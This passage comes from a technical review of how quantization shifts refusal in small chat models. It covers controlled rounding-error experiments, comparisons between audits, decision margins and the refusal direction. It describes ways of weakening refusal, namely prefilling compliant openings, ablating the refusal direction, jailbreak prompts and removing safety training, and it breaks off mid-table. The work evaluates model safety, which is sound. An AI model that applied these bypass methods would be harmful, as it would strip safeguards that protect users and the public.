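The larger figure, 19.4 points, is also imprecise. Kaya labelled all 101 pairs on which the judge's two labels differed, but these contribute only about 4.4 points. The other 15 come from a sample of 50 pairs on which the judge's labels matched. Half of those represent 393 prompts for which the judge labelled both replies harmless, so a single pair among them can move the estimate by 2.8 points. The human labels confirm the direction of the shift but give only a rough idea of its size.

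Qwen2.5-3B's refusal also weakened slightly without a fixed opening. On the same 562 requests, harmful replies rose from 1.6% to 4.3%, an increase that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. On the held-out jailbreak prompts, however, its compliance didn't change significantly (−2.3 points).

Llama-3.2-3B changed in the opposite direction. The original complied with 45.0% of the held-out jailbreak prompts and the 4-bit build with 34.8%, a drop of 10.3 points calculated from unrounded rates, with an interval of 6.2 to 14.0. Only the original complied on 54 prompts, and only the 4-bit build on 13. The 8-bit build stayed within 1.3 points of the original. When Kaya made replies to these prompts start with a fixed generic opening, the 4-bit shift nearly vanished, so it seems to depend on how the model begins its own reply.

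The drop doesn't mean that the 4-bit Llama had become better at recognising harm, because it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2% against 9.5%). Its refusal rate on ordinary safe requests with alarming words barely moved. This suggests that the build was reacting more strongly to the style of the prompt, though the 5.7-point increase comes from an exploratory comparison on 210 prompts.

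Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either setting. Its compliance with jailbreak prompts rose by 10.0 points in the exploratory set but only 3.8 in the held-out set, which is a good reason to distrust effects found while choosing a test. The model may still have changed somewhat, since the 4-bit build's refusal rate was 8.6 points lower on harmless jailbreak-style requests and its compliance rate was 3.8 points higher on SORRY-Bench.

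### Changing the weights without rounding them

To find out what caused the two significant shifts, Kaya built 16-bit models with altered versions of the rounding error *E*, which is the recovered weight minus the original weight. The table illustrates each alteration using the four weights from the earlier rounding example (0.42, −0.13, 0.06 and 0.70). The last two columns give Kaya's results for the full models.

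| Build | Error added to the four example weights | Qwen2.5-3B, fixed opening | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual 4-bit build | −0.02, +0.03, +0.04, 0 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Same error in a 16-bit model | −0.02, +0.03, +0.04, 0 | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Shuffled, three draws | e.g. +0.04, 0, −0.02, +0.03 | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three draws | e.g. −0.012, +0.037, −0.021, +0.031 | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
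| Mirrored | +0.02, −0.03, −0.04, 0 | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half | −0.01, +0.015, +0.02, 0 | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double | −0.04, +0.06, +0.08, 0 | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The 16-bit copy with the real quantization error is a check on the method. It reproduces both shifts, so neither 4-bit storage nor the code that reads it caused them. A first run on 150 prompts did not clearly reproduce Qwen2.5-3B's shift, so Kaya repeated it on all 562.

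Shuffling moves the errors to different weights within each group of 64, so every group keeps the same set of errors. If only the sizes of the errors mattered, refusal should shift in the shuffled builds as it does in the real one. The Gaussian builds replace the errors with random noise, scaled so that each row of the matrix changes by the same total amount as in the real build. They test whether any disturbance of that size is enough to change refusal.

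Mirroring subtracts the quantization error instead of adding it. If the change in refusal depends on the direction of the error, it should reverse. If it comes from disturbance in general, it should keep the same sign. Halving and doubling the error tests whether the effect grows with the size of the error.

Kaya set a rule for interpreting the results. A shift counts as the *model's lean* if the random builds share its sign, with an interval that excludes zero, and mirroring doesn't reverse it. It counts as *rounding-specific* if mirroring reverses it, with an interval that excludes zero, or if the random builds average near zero and the real build clearly differs from them.

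Both shifts met the second condition for being rounding-specific. The six random builds averaged +0.4 points in Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 in Llama-3.2-3B, and both intervals included zero. The real builds differed from those averages by +5.8 points in Qwen and −9.1 in Llama. Mirroring reversed the sign of both estimates, but neither reversal was significant by itself.

Compliance changed more steadily with the scaled errors. From the mirrored error to the doubled one, it rose almost linearly in Qwen2.5-3B, by 4.6 points per unit of error, and fell almost linearly in Llama-3.2-3B, by 7.2 points per unit. Random flips of individual labels would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

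The term "rounding-specific" can suggest more than the results support. A straight line shows that this pattern of errors pushes the model in a consistent direction, but a random pattern might also give a straight line, and Kaya didn't scale the random ones. There were also only six random draws, so if Llama's real error were just a seventh, it would have a one in seven chance of giving the lowest compliance. The results fit a simple account in which each pattern of errors, including the rounding error, has its own effect on refusal. They are strong evidence against the idea that every disturbance pushes a given model in the same direction.

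The Llama-3.2-3B results don't rule out that idea. Its shuffled builds all became less compliant, by nearly five points on average, while its Gaussian builds didn't. Kaya estimates that up to a third of the real shift keeps its sign when the error's sign is reversed. The sizes of the errors or how they are grouped may therefore contribute to the shift.

General damage to the model does not explain the shifts. Kaya measured how well each build predicted the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts. Perplexity rose by about 4% for the default 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B and by 6% or 7% for its random builds, although the random builds' average shift in refusal was far smaller. With half the real quantization error, perplexity rose by only about 0.5%, but the model was already 5.8 points less compliant.

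### Other quantizers, other errors

If the pattern of errors matters, quantizers that round differently should give different results at similar bit widths, and they do.

| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, fixed opening | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default 4-bit | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | Build failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
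| Q4_K_M, in llama.cpp | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

AWQ reproduced the shift only in Qwen2.5-3B, and MXFP4 only in Llama-3.2-3B. MXFP4 raised Qwen2.5-3B's perplexity by about 30%, twice as much as the default build did, without making the model more compliant. Q4_K_M shifted neither model significantly, though it changed 15.8% and 11.5% of the labels.

Extra bits don't account for Q4_K_M's result in Qwen2.5-3B. An MLX build with smaller groups also used 5.00 bits per weight, and its harmful replies rose by 4.1 points. In another build, which kept some layers at 6 bits, they rose by 8.0 points. A developer therefore can't assume that a slightly larger 4-bit file is safer, or that Q4_K_M will leave a different model's refusals unchanged.

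Kaya also looked for a warning sign inside the models, along the "refusal direction", a pattern in the activations that other researchers have tied to refusing. In Qwen2.5-3B, the real error lowered the activation along this direction by 0.80, the mirrored error raised it by 0.13, and the doubled error lowered it by 2.16. However, a drop along this direction did not always come with a significant change in behaviour. MXFP4 lowered the activation by 0.61 and one Gaussian build lowered it by 0.66, but neither significantly changed how often the model complied. On jailbreak prompts, the default build lowered it by 1.42, also without a significant shift in behaviour.

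The correlation was −0.44 across Qwen2.5-3B's 15 builds, which was not significant, and −0.54 across Llama-3.2-3B's 14 builds, which was barely significant. Llama's doubled build had the largest behavioural shift but moved the wrong way along the direction. The measurement therefore can't replace a test of the replies.

### Why did another audit find a collapse in Llama-3.2-3B?

Kadadekar's *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* reports that Llama-3.2-3B refused 22.7 points less often after AWQ and 20.9 points less often after GPTQ. Kaya's AWQ build of the same model complied about as often as the original, and Kaya's GPTQ build complied less often. The two tests differed in much more than their rounding errors, so the difference between builds is only one possible explanation. Many of the details come from *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), produced by Kadadekar's own research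 project, Banterhearts.

| | Kadadekar | Kaya |
|---|---|---|
| Quantizing software | AutoAWQ, AutoGPTQ | mlx-lm |
| Weights per group | 128 | 64 |
| Program that ran the original | Ollama | mlx-lm |
| Program that ran the AWQ and GPTQ builds | Transformers | mlx-lm |
| Prompts | 100 direct harmful requests, 120 jailbreak prompts | 400 jailbreak prompts |
| Outcome | Whether the reply refused | Whether the content complied |
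| Longest reply | 256 tokens | 128 tokens |

The change of program is the most worrying difference. The 16-bit original ran in Ollama, a program built on llama.cpp, while the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in Hugging Face's Transformers library (Banterhearts, *Technical Report 134 v3*, 2026). The drop of 21 to 23 points therefore includes any effect of switching programs. All 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds in the audit ran in Transformers, so comparing those formats with the safer-looking GGUF files also means comparing Transformers with Ollama.

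As with Gemma 4's conversion, a change of chat template could produce such an effect without any rounding. Banterhearts states that all formats received the same prompt templates, but the models may still have received different tokens. Its researchers knew of the general problem, since the subtitle of Banterhearts' *Conclusive Report 134-137* (2026) lists "backend-driven template divergence" among the report's subjects.

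In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran the smaller Llama-3.2-1B in Transformers at 16 bits and at 4 bits, using its chat template both times. On 520 direct harmful requests, the share it failed to refuse was only 0.4 points higher at 4 bits. Kadadekar had measured losses of 62 and 68 points in AWQ and GPTQ builds of the same model. The difference gives some reason to suspect that something other than the quantizers caused those losses, but Abbas and colleagues used NF4 and didn't test AWQ or GPTQ, so the quantizers could still be responsible.

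The measured change in refusal also depends on how refusals are detected. Kadadekar's headline figures match those from a keyword detector, which looks for standard refusal phrases. The detector found refusals in 76.4% of the original Llama-3.2-3B's replies, while a judge model found them in 100%. For the Q4_K_M build, the detector recorded a drop of 10 points and the judge recorded none, so the detector's error evidently changed with quantization.

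Even so, the detector can't fully explain the drops, because the judge also recorded large ones for AWQ and GPTQ, to 77.3% and 78.2%. But a model that stops refusing doesn't always give harmful help. Across eight small models at 4 bits, Abbas and colleagues measured a 4.7-point drop in refusals with a corrected keyword detector, but estimated from human labels that harmful compliance rose by only 2.6 points. Kadadekar's judge had to label each reply as either refusal or compliance, with no separate label for incoherent replies.

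The prompts also differed greatly in difficulty. By the judge's labels, Kadadekar's original model refused every prompt, while Kaya's complied with 45% of the jailbreak prompts. Kaya also tested the default 4-bit Llama on direct requests without a fixed opening, where harmful replies fell from 6.4% to 4.4%, but didn't test the AWQ and GPTQ builds on those requests. Those builds might have refused fewer easy requests than the original model while refusing difficult ones about as often.

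Comparable tests on another Llama model found much smaller losses. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* reports that safe replies from Llama-3.1-8B fell by 2.6 points after AWQ and 4.6 after GPTQ. These results make a general collapse under these quantizers unlikely, but they can't establish what happened in the 3B model.

Neither audit varied group size, quantizing software, program, prompts or outcome one at a time, so their separate effects on Llama-3.2-3B remain untested. The easiest useful experiment would be to run the original model in Transformers on Kadadekar's prompts, checking that it receives the same tokens as the quantized builds. If it also refused about 20 points less than in Ollama, rounding would not be the cause. Until someone does this, the reported collapse is a reason to test AWQ and GPTQ builds, but weak evidence that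 those methods destroy refusal.

### Limits of Kaya's study

The study covers three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters from two developers, and the controls cover only one setting in each of two models. Three shuffled and three Gaussian draws give a rough idea of what random disturbances do, but they can't show how often a random error would cause a shift as large as the one caused by the real quantization error.

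Greedy decoding also limits the results, since chat apps usually sample. Kaya ran some sampled tests with the opening fixed. Two runs of the same original model disagreed on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama-3.2-3B, almost as often as an original and its 4-bit build disagreed under the same sampling. Kaya didn't repeat the jailbreak test with sampling.

The 128-token limit cut off many replies before their outcome was clear. Tripling the limit on 150 prompts per setting left Llama-3.2-3B's shift at −10.7 points and raised Qwen2.5-3B's from +4.0 to +6.0, so truncation probably didn't cause either shift.

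The human labels are a weaker point because Kaya was the only annotator, and agreement with the judge fell below the preset threshold for two of the three models. Kaya had planned to label another 100 pairs if that happened but didn't. The labels also cover only the test with the fixed opening, so the evidence for Llama-3.2-3B's drop on jailbreak prompts comes from automated judges. The drop was 10.3 points with the main judge and 7.2 with a second, Llama Guard 3.

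## What inside the model makes refusal sensitive to rounding?

Rounding is most likely to reverse a refusal when the original model gave refusing only a slightly higher probability than complying. This explanation has the best support, although much of the evidence comes from decisions other than refusal. It is better at predicting which prompts will get a different response than whether a build will refuse more or less overall. Other explanations are based on findings that refusal depends on the first few tokens of a reply and on one pattern in the activations, or on the idea that rounding erases the small weight changes made by safety training. Developers cannot yet use any of them to predict which builds will lose refusals.

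### How a small error flips a refusal

Before each token of a reply, a model gives every possible token a score. Suppose that only two openings matter, "I can't" and "Sure". The *decision margin* is the difference between their scores at the first token:

m = score for refusing − score for complying

With greedy decoding, the model refuses whenever the margin *m* is positive. With sampling at temperature 1.0, it refuses with probability 1/(1 + e^−m), which is 95% for a margin of 3 and 55% for a margin of 0.2.

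Rounding the weights makes small changes to the model's scores for refusing and complying. If the refusal score falls by 0.2 and the compliance score rises by 0.1, the margin in favour of refusing falls by 0.3. Under greedy decoding, the model still refuses a prompt whose margin was 3, but it now complies with one whose margin was 0.2.

Suppose that these changes vary from prompt to prompt like random noise with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The chance that a decision flips is then

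P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) applies this formula to refusals when the attention cache is compressed. With σ = 0.5, a margin of 0.25 flips 31% of the time, a margin of 1 flips 2.3% of the time, and a margin of 2 almost never flips.

Flips between refusal and compliance can cancel or add up. The table shows three invented models, each given 1,000 harmful prompts, with σ = 0.5. For each model, 200 prompts have a margin of +0.25 (weak refusals) or −0.25 (weak compliances), and the rest have margins too far from zero to flip.

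| Model | Weak refusals | Weak compliances | Average change in margin | Refusals lost | Refusals gained | Churn | Shift in ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 100 | 100 | 0 | 31 | 31 | 6.2% | 0 |
| Lopsided | 160 | 40 | 0 | 49 | 12 | 6.2% | +3.7 |
| Pushed | 100 | 100 | −0.2 | 46 | 18 | 6.4% | +2.8 |

The lopsided model complies more often after rounding because it has more weak refusals to lose, even though the noise is not biased towards either side. At the extreme, a model that refuses every prompt in a test can only change by refusing less. In the pushed model, the rounding error itself pushes answers towards complying. Churn is nearly the same in all three models, so it can't be used to tell which of them has become less safe.

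Random or mirrored errors would also make the lopsided model comply more often, whereas mirroring would reverse the shift in the pushed model. Kaya's controls fit a push better, since the effects of random errors averaged out near zero and mirrored errors moved both estimates the other way. The margin formula doesn't explain where a push comes from, which depends on how a particular pattern of errors interacts with a particular model.

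*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents choosing which software tool to call. When quantization changes a close decision, the agent usually switches to the option that already ranked second, so the quantized agents mostly repeated mistakes that the originals had made occasionally. By the same logic, a quantized build should lose refusals mainly on the kinds of request that the original sometimes answered.

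### Do the least certain decisions break first?

*A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips Under Post-Training Quantization* (Razan and Shivam, 2026) tested this on refusals. It measured first-token margins and compared real 4-bit rounding error with random noise spread evenly over the weights. According to Kaya's summary, the refusals that flipped were those with the smallest margins in the original model, as the margin account predicts. However, rounding caused more flips than the noise model predicted. Margins can therefore help identify vulnerable prompts, even if random noise does not reliably predict how many will flip.

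There is far more data on social bias. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) quantized ten chat models in five ways and evaluated 5.1 million replies. For questions with fixed answers, they measured uncertainty on a scale from 0 (certain) to 1 (evenly split between the options). Answers with uncertainty above 0.66 changed 10% to 20% of the time after quantization, while those below 0.33 changed less than 2% of the time on most datasets. In one dataset, where the models chose "cannot answer" with near certainty, fewer than 1% of answers changed.

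This correlation could arise because difficult questions make models uncertain and, for some other reason, also make their answers easier for quantization to change. Hua and colleagues therefore tuned models to be less certain before quantizing them, and more answers flipped. This is better evidence that uncertainty itself makes an answer vulnerable to quantization.

The flips often cancelled out. Where overall bias scores changed significantly, the changes clustered around zero, and in one dataset 21% of replies flipped without a significant change in the overall score. Within the same model, bias worsened for some social groups and improved for others. An overall refusal rate could similarly stay about the same if a build refused fewer requests about weapons and more about medicine.

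Other kinds of decision also tend to flip when the margin is small. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studied reward models, which score replies during training. Across 30 combinations of model and quantizer, at least 89% of flips occurred where the original margin was less than twice σ. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits, and about half of all token choices with a margin below 0.1 flipped.

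For reward models, however, the formula predicted too many flips, while Razan and Shivam's noise model predicted too few. This is probably because *The Vulnerability Window* measured σ from the scores of the actual quantized models, while Razan and Shivam started from artificial noise in the weights. Using margins to predict the number of flips in a particular build would require measuring that build's noise, which means running it anyway.

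Wide margins would explain why refusal often survives rounding. *QuantiBias* (2026) found that models kept refusing at lower precision while their open-ended replies became more biased, and attributed the difference to wide margins for refusal and narrow ones for bias. Many audits use blunt requests for dangerous help, where margins are probably wide, whereas jailbreak prompts are designed to narrow them.

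According to Kaya's summary, *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them* (Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama, 2026) studied sixteen models and found that quantization shrinks margins rather than adding random noise. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of small decision models, describes the proposed shrinkage as roughly linear.

If every margin shrank by the same proportion, none would change sign, so greedy decoding would give the same first token, but the probabilities used in sampling would change. Shrinking a margin from 3 to 2.4 raises the chance of complying from 4.7% to 8.3%, so a build could pass a greedy test and still answer more harmful requests in an app that samples. Hua and colleagues' results are evidence against margins shrinking in general, because their models were about as uncertain overall after quantization as before. But their questions concerned bias, and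 Wu and colleagues found that the effect differs between kinds of decision.

Different quantizers may also disturb the same prompts. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods on web text. Texts with large errors under one method tended to have large errors under the other, with an average correlation of 0.82. Two quantizers could still shift refusal in opposite directions, because the correlation reflects the size of the errors, not whether they favour refusing or complying.

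### Refusal depends on the first few tokens

The margin at the first token matters because a model builds each token on the ones before it. A reply that begins "I can't help with that" naturally continues as a refusal, but after "Sure, here is" the model would have to reverse course to refuse. Kaya cites *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* by Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) for the finding that refusal is concentrated in the first few tokens, and that starting the reply with compliant words bypasses refusal even at full precision.

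*ALIGNBEAM* (2026) suggests that a few tokens can determine whether a model refuses. The method blends a safety-trained model's token scores into another model's reply. A Llama-3.1-8B model refused 17.5% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set. Searching over candidate openings raised this to 30.4%, and blending the scores for three tokens raised it to 92.7%. Continuing past the sixth token added only about four points across two benchmarks. If three tokens can restore most refusals, a rounding error that changes one early token can plausibly undo a refusal.

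Rounding can also affect refusal later in the reply. Kaya's 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful content more often than the original even when the opening of its reply was fixed, and the increase was similar (6.8 points) when two tokens were fixed instead of eight. Rounding seems to have made this model less likely to return to a refusal after starting to comply. A test that measured only the first token's margin would have missed this, though it might have detected the shift in Llama-3.2-3B, which depended on how the model began its reply.

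In *Quantization Breaks the Format*, Park, Kim and Lee (2026) studied the same weakness in GGUF builds of on-device models. They began the model's turn in the chat template with the start of a compliant reply. According to Kaya's summary, failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models. This is a concern for phones, where small models and low bit widths are most attractive, but it is weak evidence about ordinary 4-bit builds.

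People who hold a model's weights can remove its safety training directly, so they have little need to force the opening of its reply. A forced opening could still matter in an app that hides the weights but lets users edit the model's reply and ask it to continue. A refusal test for such an app would be incomplete if the model always chose its own opening.

### The refusal direction survives rounding

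Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in many chat models depends on one direction in the activations. An activation is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain how to find the direction. A researcher runs harmful and harmless prompts through the model, averages the activations for each set, and subtracts:

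r = average for harmful prompts − average for harmless prompts

Each layer and token position gives a candidate. The researcher keeps the one that best controls refusal on a separate set of prompts, and checks it with two interventions. One removes the direction from every activation *x* while the model reads harmful prompts:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Here r̂ is *r* scaled to a length of 1. If the model stops refusing, that direction was necessary for refusal. The other intervention adds *r* while the model reads harmless prompts. If the model starts refusing them, the direction is enough to cause refusal.

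Chhabra and Khalili repeated the procedure on compressed copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They compared each copy's refusal direction with the original's by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. For AWQ and an 8-bit method called LLM.int8(), the similarity was between 0.99 and 0.996, and the direction came from the same layer and token position as in the original model. Pruning, which sets some weights to zero, changed the direction much more, with similarities from 0.34 to 0.90.

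Chhabra and Khalili's results don't establish their conclusion that quantized models stay safe because they keep the original refusal mechanism. They report attack success rates for the original and pruned models, but rely on earlier work for the safety of quantized models. Chen and colleagues found that AWQ weakened refusal in the same Llama-2 model. The two groups' AWQ builds may have differed, but this finding is reason enough not to treat a surviving refusal direction as proof that a model still refuses.

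Even among the pruned copies, similarity to the original predicted behaviour poorly. Two versions of Llama-2 had similarities of 0.35 and 0.34, but one complied with 17% of direct harmful requests, close to the original's 16%, while the other complied with 60%.

Rounding can stop a model from refusing harmful prompts without changing its refusal direction. Suppose a model refuses whenever an activation's component along r̂ exceeds 2, and that before rounding, harmful prompts average 3 and harmless prompts average 0. If rounding lowers only the harmful average, to 1.5, *r* becomes half as long but keeps the same direction, so the cosine similarity is still 1. Yet the average harmful prompt no longer reaches the threshold. Measuring each prompt's position along the direction would detect this drop, but in Kaya's tests even that didn't reliably predict which builds would behave differently.

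Refusal may also depend on a small part of the network. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) cites studies that trace safety behaviour to 50 attention heads in Llama models, and more than 90% of the causal effect to as few as 5% of neurons. If so, a quantizer that does little damage on average could still damage refusal when its errors fall on those heads or neurons.

Training affects how concentrated refusal is in particular layers. Nguyen and colleagues trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters to refuse, using example replies, preference pairs, or examples that included reasoning about why a request was harmful. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the refusal direction was strongest in the middle layers after training on examples or preferences. After training with reasoning, it strengthened gradually across the layers. The same quantizer could therefore affect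 two chat models with similar refusal rates differently, though Nguyen and colleagues didn't test this.

In all three models, the layers with the greatest causal influence on refusal came late in the network. Chang and colleagues found that the texts most damaged by quantization also rely on precise activations in late layers. These results make late layers a sensible place to look for damage to refusal, but they don't show that rounding those layers causes the damage.

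There is also evidence that refusal is fairly robust. Peng and colleagues (2024), cited by Kaya, found that random changes to a model's weights leave its average safety intact as long as the weights stay within a certain distance of the trained model. Many 4-bit builds may stay within that distance, even though some individual decisions flip.

### Internal measurements did not identify the dangerous builds

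If one of these mechanisms explained most lost refusals, measuring it should separate the builds that lost many from those that didn't. Kadadekar tried this in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, with six original models and eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds. Seven of the eleven counted as dangerous, meaning their refusal rate fell by at least 10 points while a measure of text quality fell by no more than 2. Refusal rates in those seven builds fell by 12 to 68 points.

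| Probe | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First-token entropy | Change in uncertainty about the first token | No clear difference between dangerous and neutral builds |
| Refusal direction | Cosine similarity to the original's direction | Above 0.97 in every quantized build |
| Calibration drift | Change in the model's confidence | No clear difference |
| Safety-associated neurons | Rounding error in neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts | 1.39 times the error of other neurons, but no clear difference between dangerous builds and the rest |

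The neuron result is the most suggestive. Kadadekar selected the 5% of neurons in each tested layer whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. Rounding caused more error in these neurons than in others, and the difference is very unlikely to be chance. But it appeared across the builds generally, so it can't explain why some lost refusals and others didn't. It may not be specific to safety either, because neurons with large differences in activation may also have larger weights, which need coarser rounding steps. Testing neurons selected for a distinction unrelated to safety, such as questions versus statements, would help to show whether the effect is specific to safety.

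The entropy result is only weak evidence against the margin account. Entropy measures uncertainty over all possible first tokens, not the gap between refusing and complying. An average over many prompts can also stay the same while the responses to the few prompts with narrow margins flip.

With only eleven quantized builds, the probes could have detected only a strong relationship. The refusal losses are also uncertain, because the behavioural test ran the originals and the quantized builds in different programs. For the probes, both were loaded through Hugging Face's software. If the change of program, rather than rounding, caused much of the apparent loss, the probes would have found no internal cause for that part.

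### Can rounding erase safety training?

Safety training adjusts weights that pretraining has already set. If those adjustments are much smaller than the quantizer's steps, it seems rounding should remove them. For example, if safety training raises a weight from 0.420 to 0.422 and the step is 0.1, both values round to 0.4.

Other weights sit closer to a rounding boundary. An update of 0.002 that moves a weight from 0.449 to 0.451 changes its rounded value from 0.4 to 0.5. If weights are spread evenly between the levels, an update of this size moves 0.002/0.1, or 2%, of them across a boundary. Each of those changes by a full step of 0.1, so the average change across all weights is 2% of 0.1, which is still 0.002. Rounding therefore preserves the update on average, but turns a small change in every weight into a large change in a few.

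The effect of rounding therefore depends on how many weights safety training changes. Suppose that training raises 10,000 weights by 0.002 each, and that these changes simply add up to favour refusing. The total is 20. After rounding, about 200 weights have moved up by 0.1, so the total is still about 20, with a standard deviation of 1.4. If training raised only 100 weights, the intended total would be 0.2, the standard deviation would be 0.14, and there would be a 13% chance that no weight changed level. At 8 bits, with the earlier example's step of about 0.0055, about 36% of the weights would change level and the standard deviation would be much smaller.

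This calculation assumes simple round-to-nearest with the same step size before and after training. It also leaves out the fact that, on real inputs, some rounding errors matter more than others. Still, the calculation suggests that broad safety training should survive rounding better than a small patch, such as a late fix that slightly changes a few weights to block one kind of request.

The best-known support for erasure comes from research on *unlearning*, or fine-tuning a model to lose particular knowledge. Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported that supposedly unlearned knowledge could return after quantization. Refusal is similar in one respect, since a model that declines to explain how to make a weapon may still hold the information. Safety training can also change some of the network's weights only minimally, according to Jain and colleagues (2024), as cited by Nguyen and colleagues.

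However, 4-bit chat models mostly don't move back towards their pretrained versions, as they should if rounding generally erased safety training. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the pretrained Gemma 2 9B complied with 72.1% of a set of StrongREJECT prompts that included jailbreaks. When Prosvirnin and colleagues rounded the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to 4 bits, its rate of harmful replies to StrongREJECT requests did not rise. The two tests used different prompts and judges, but a return to anything like the pretrained model's behaviour would have been obvious.

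Erasure would also have made Llama-3.2-3B refuse fewer jailbreak prompts, but the model refused more after Kaya rounded it. Unlearning may be more vulnerable to erasure than refusal is, because it aims to suppress specific knowledge while leaving everything else unchanged, which favours small updates. Refusal is learned as part of much broader chat training.

A researcher could test the idea on any model whose developer publishes both the pretrained and the chat weights. They could subtract one from the other to get the update, then compare its size with the quantizer's step in each layer. Rounding both versions and subtracting again would show how much of the update remains. The update includes everything the model learned in chat training, so the researcher would still need to test which part affects refusal.

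## Does quantizing activations or the attention cache add risk?

Most of the tests described so far rounded only a model's weights. Many phone builds also round the activations, and some programs round the attention cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. Rounding either to 4 bits or fewer can remove much of a model's refusal behaviour, often along with its general ability. At 8 bits, most results show little change, but in one study a model that had refused nearly every harmful request complied with a third or more of them after rounding.

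### Why activations are harder to round

A quantizer rounds each weight once, when it makes the model file, so the error in that weight is the same for every prompt. The model computes activations as it processes a prompt, so their rounding errors change with the text. Activations also include outliers, a few very large values that force the quantizer to space its levels too widely to represent the other values accurately.

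Suppose four activations are 0.5, −0.3, 0.8 and 20. A *dynamic* scale sets the quantization step from the largest value, 20. The developer sets a *static* scale in advance, in this example from calibration text whose largest activation was 8.

| Scale | 0.5 becomes | −0.3 becomes | 0.8 becomes | 20 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic, 8-bit | 0.47 | −0.31 | 0.79 | 20 |
| Static, 8-bit | 0.50 | −0.31 | 0.82 | 8 |
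| Dynamic, 4-bit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Static, 4-bit | 0 | 0 | 1.14 | 8 |

At 8 bits, the dynamic scale keeps all four values roughly intact, while the static scale cuts the outlier to 8. At 4 bits, the dynamic scale keeps the outlier but erases the other three. Which scale is safer for refusal therefore depends on which of these values the model uses to refuse. Calibration text is often ordinary prose, so an oddly worded jailbreak prompt might produce activations outside the static range. Static scales could harm refusal in particular this way, but none of the studies below tested it.

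Phones often use static scales anyway, because finding the largest value takes time. *Quant.npu* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a phone's NPU needs at least seven vector instructions to find the largest of just 128 numbers. NPUs also work fastest when a whole set of activations shares one scale, which means one outlier affects all of them. When the researchers prepared SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct using dynamic scales and then converted it to static ones, its accuracy fell by 15.61%.

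*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* reports that dynamic methods are more stable than static ones. But its static methods include GPTQ and AWQ, which don't round activations, so this is not a comparison of static and dynamic activation scales.

### Rounding weights and activations to 4 bits

Recent W4A4 methods reduce outliers by *rotation*. They multiply the activations by a matrix that mixes the channels, and multiply the weights by its inverse so the layer's output stays the same. Rotating the four activations above with a standard matrix gives 10.5, −9.2, −10.3 and 10.0. These values are similar in size, so a 4-bit grid can represent all of them.

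*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares six existing methods on Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights and activations (W4A4). The last four methods in the table use rotation.

| Build | Perplexity | SafetyBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.23 | 62.6% |
| Round-to-nearest | 118.39 | 37.5% |
| GPTQ | 60.80 | 36.6% |
| DuQuant | 9.22 | 51.6% |
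| QuaRot | 8.81 | 54.8% |
| SpinQuant | 8.57 | 54.9% |
| OSTQuant | 8.29 | 57.5% |

The two lowest scores probably reflect guessing. Round-to-nearest and GPTQ builds of another model, Qwen2-7B, scored 36.5% and 36.9%, although their perplexities were above 5,000 and they could hardly have understood the questions. The rotation methods kept Llama usable, but its score still fell by 5 to 11 points. With a method that Wee and colleagues designed to protect safety, it fell by 2.5 points.

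SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test that can fail to detect even the complete removal of a model's refusal behaviour, so these losses show only that the builds became worse at recognising safe answers. Wee and colleagues also measured how often Qwen2-7B complied with harmful AdvBench requests. They report that with most existing methods, the quantized models lost safety knowledge, became easier to jailbreak, or both.

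The W4A4 results don't separate the effect of quantizing activations from that of quantizing weights. But weight-only GPTQ left Llama-3.1-8B usable in other tests, so the 4-bit activations probably caused most of the damage here.

### Refusal when only the activations are rounded

In *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the weights at 16 bits and rounded only the activations. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the 520 requests in AdvBench and judged the replies with a classifier they had tuned on 120 hand-labelled examples.

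| Activations | Quantizer | Attack success rate | Perplexity |
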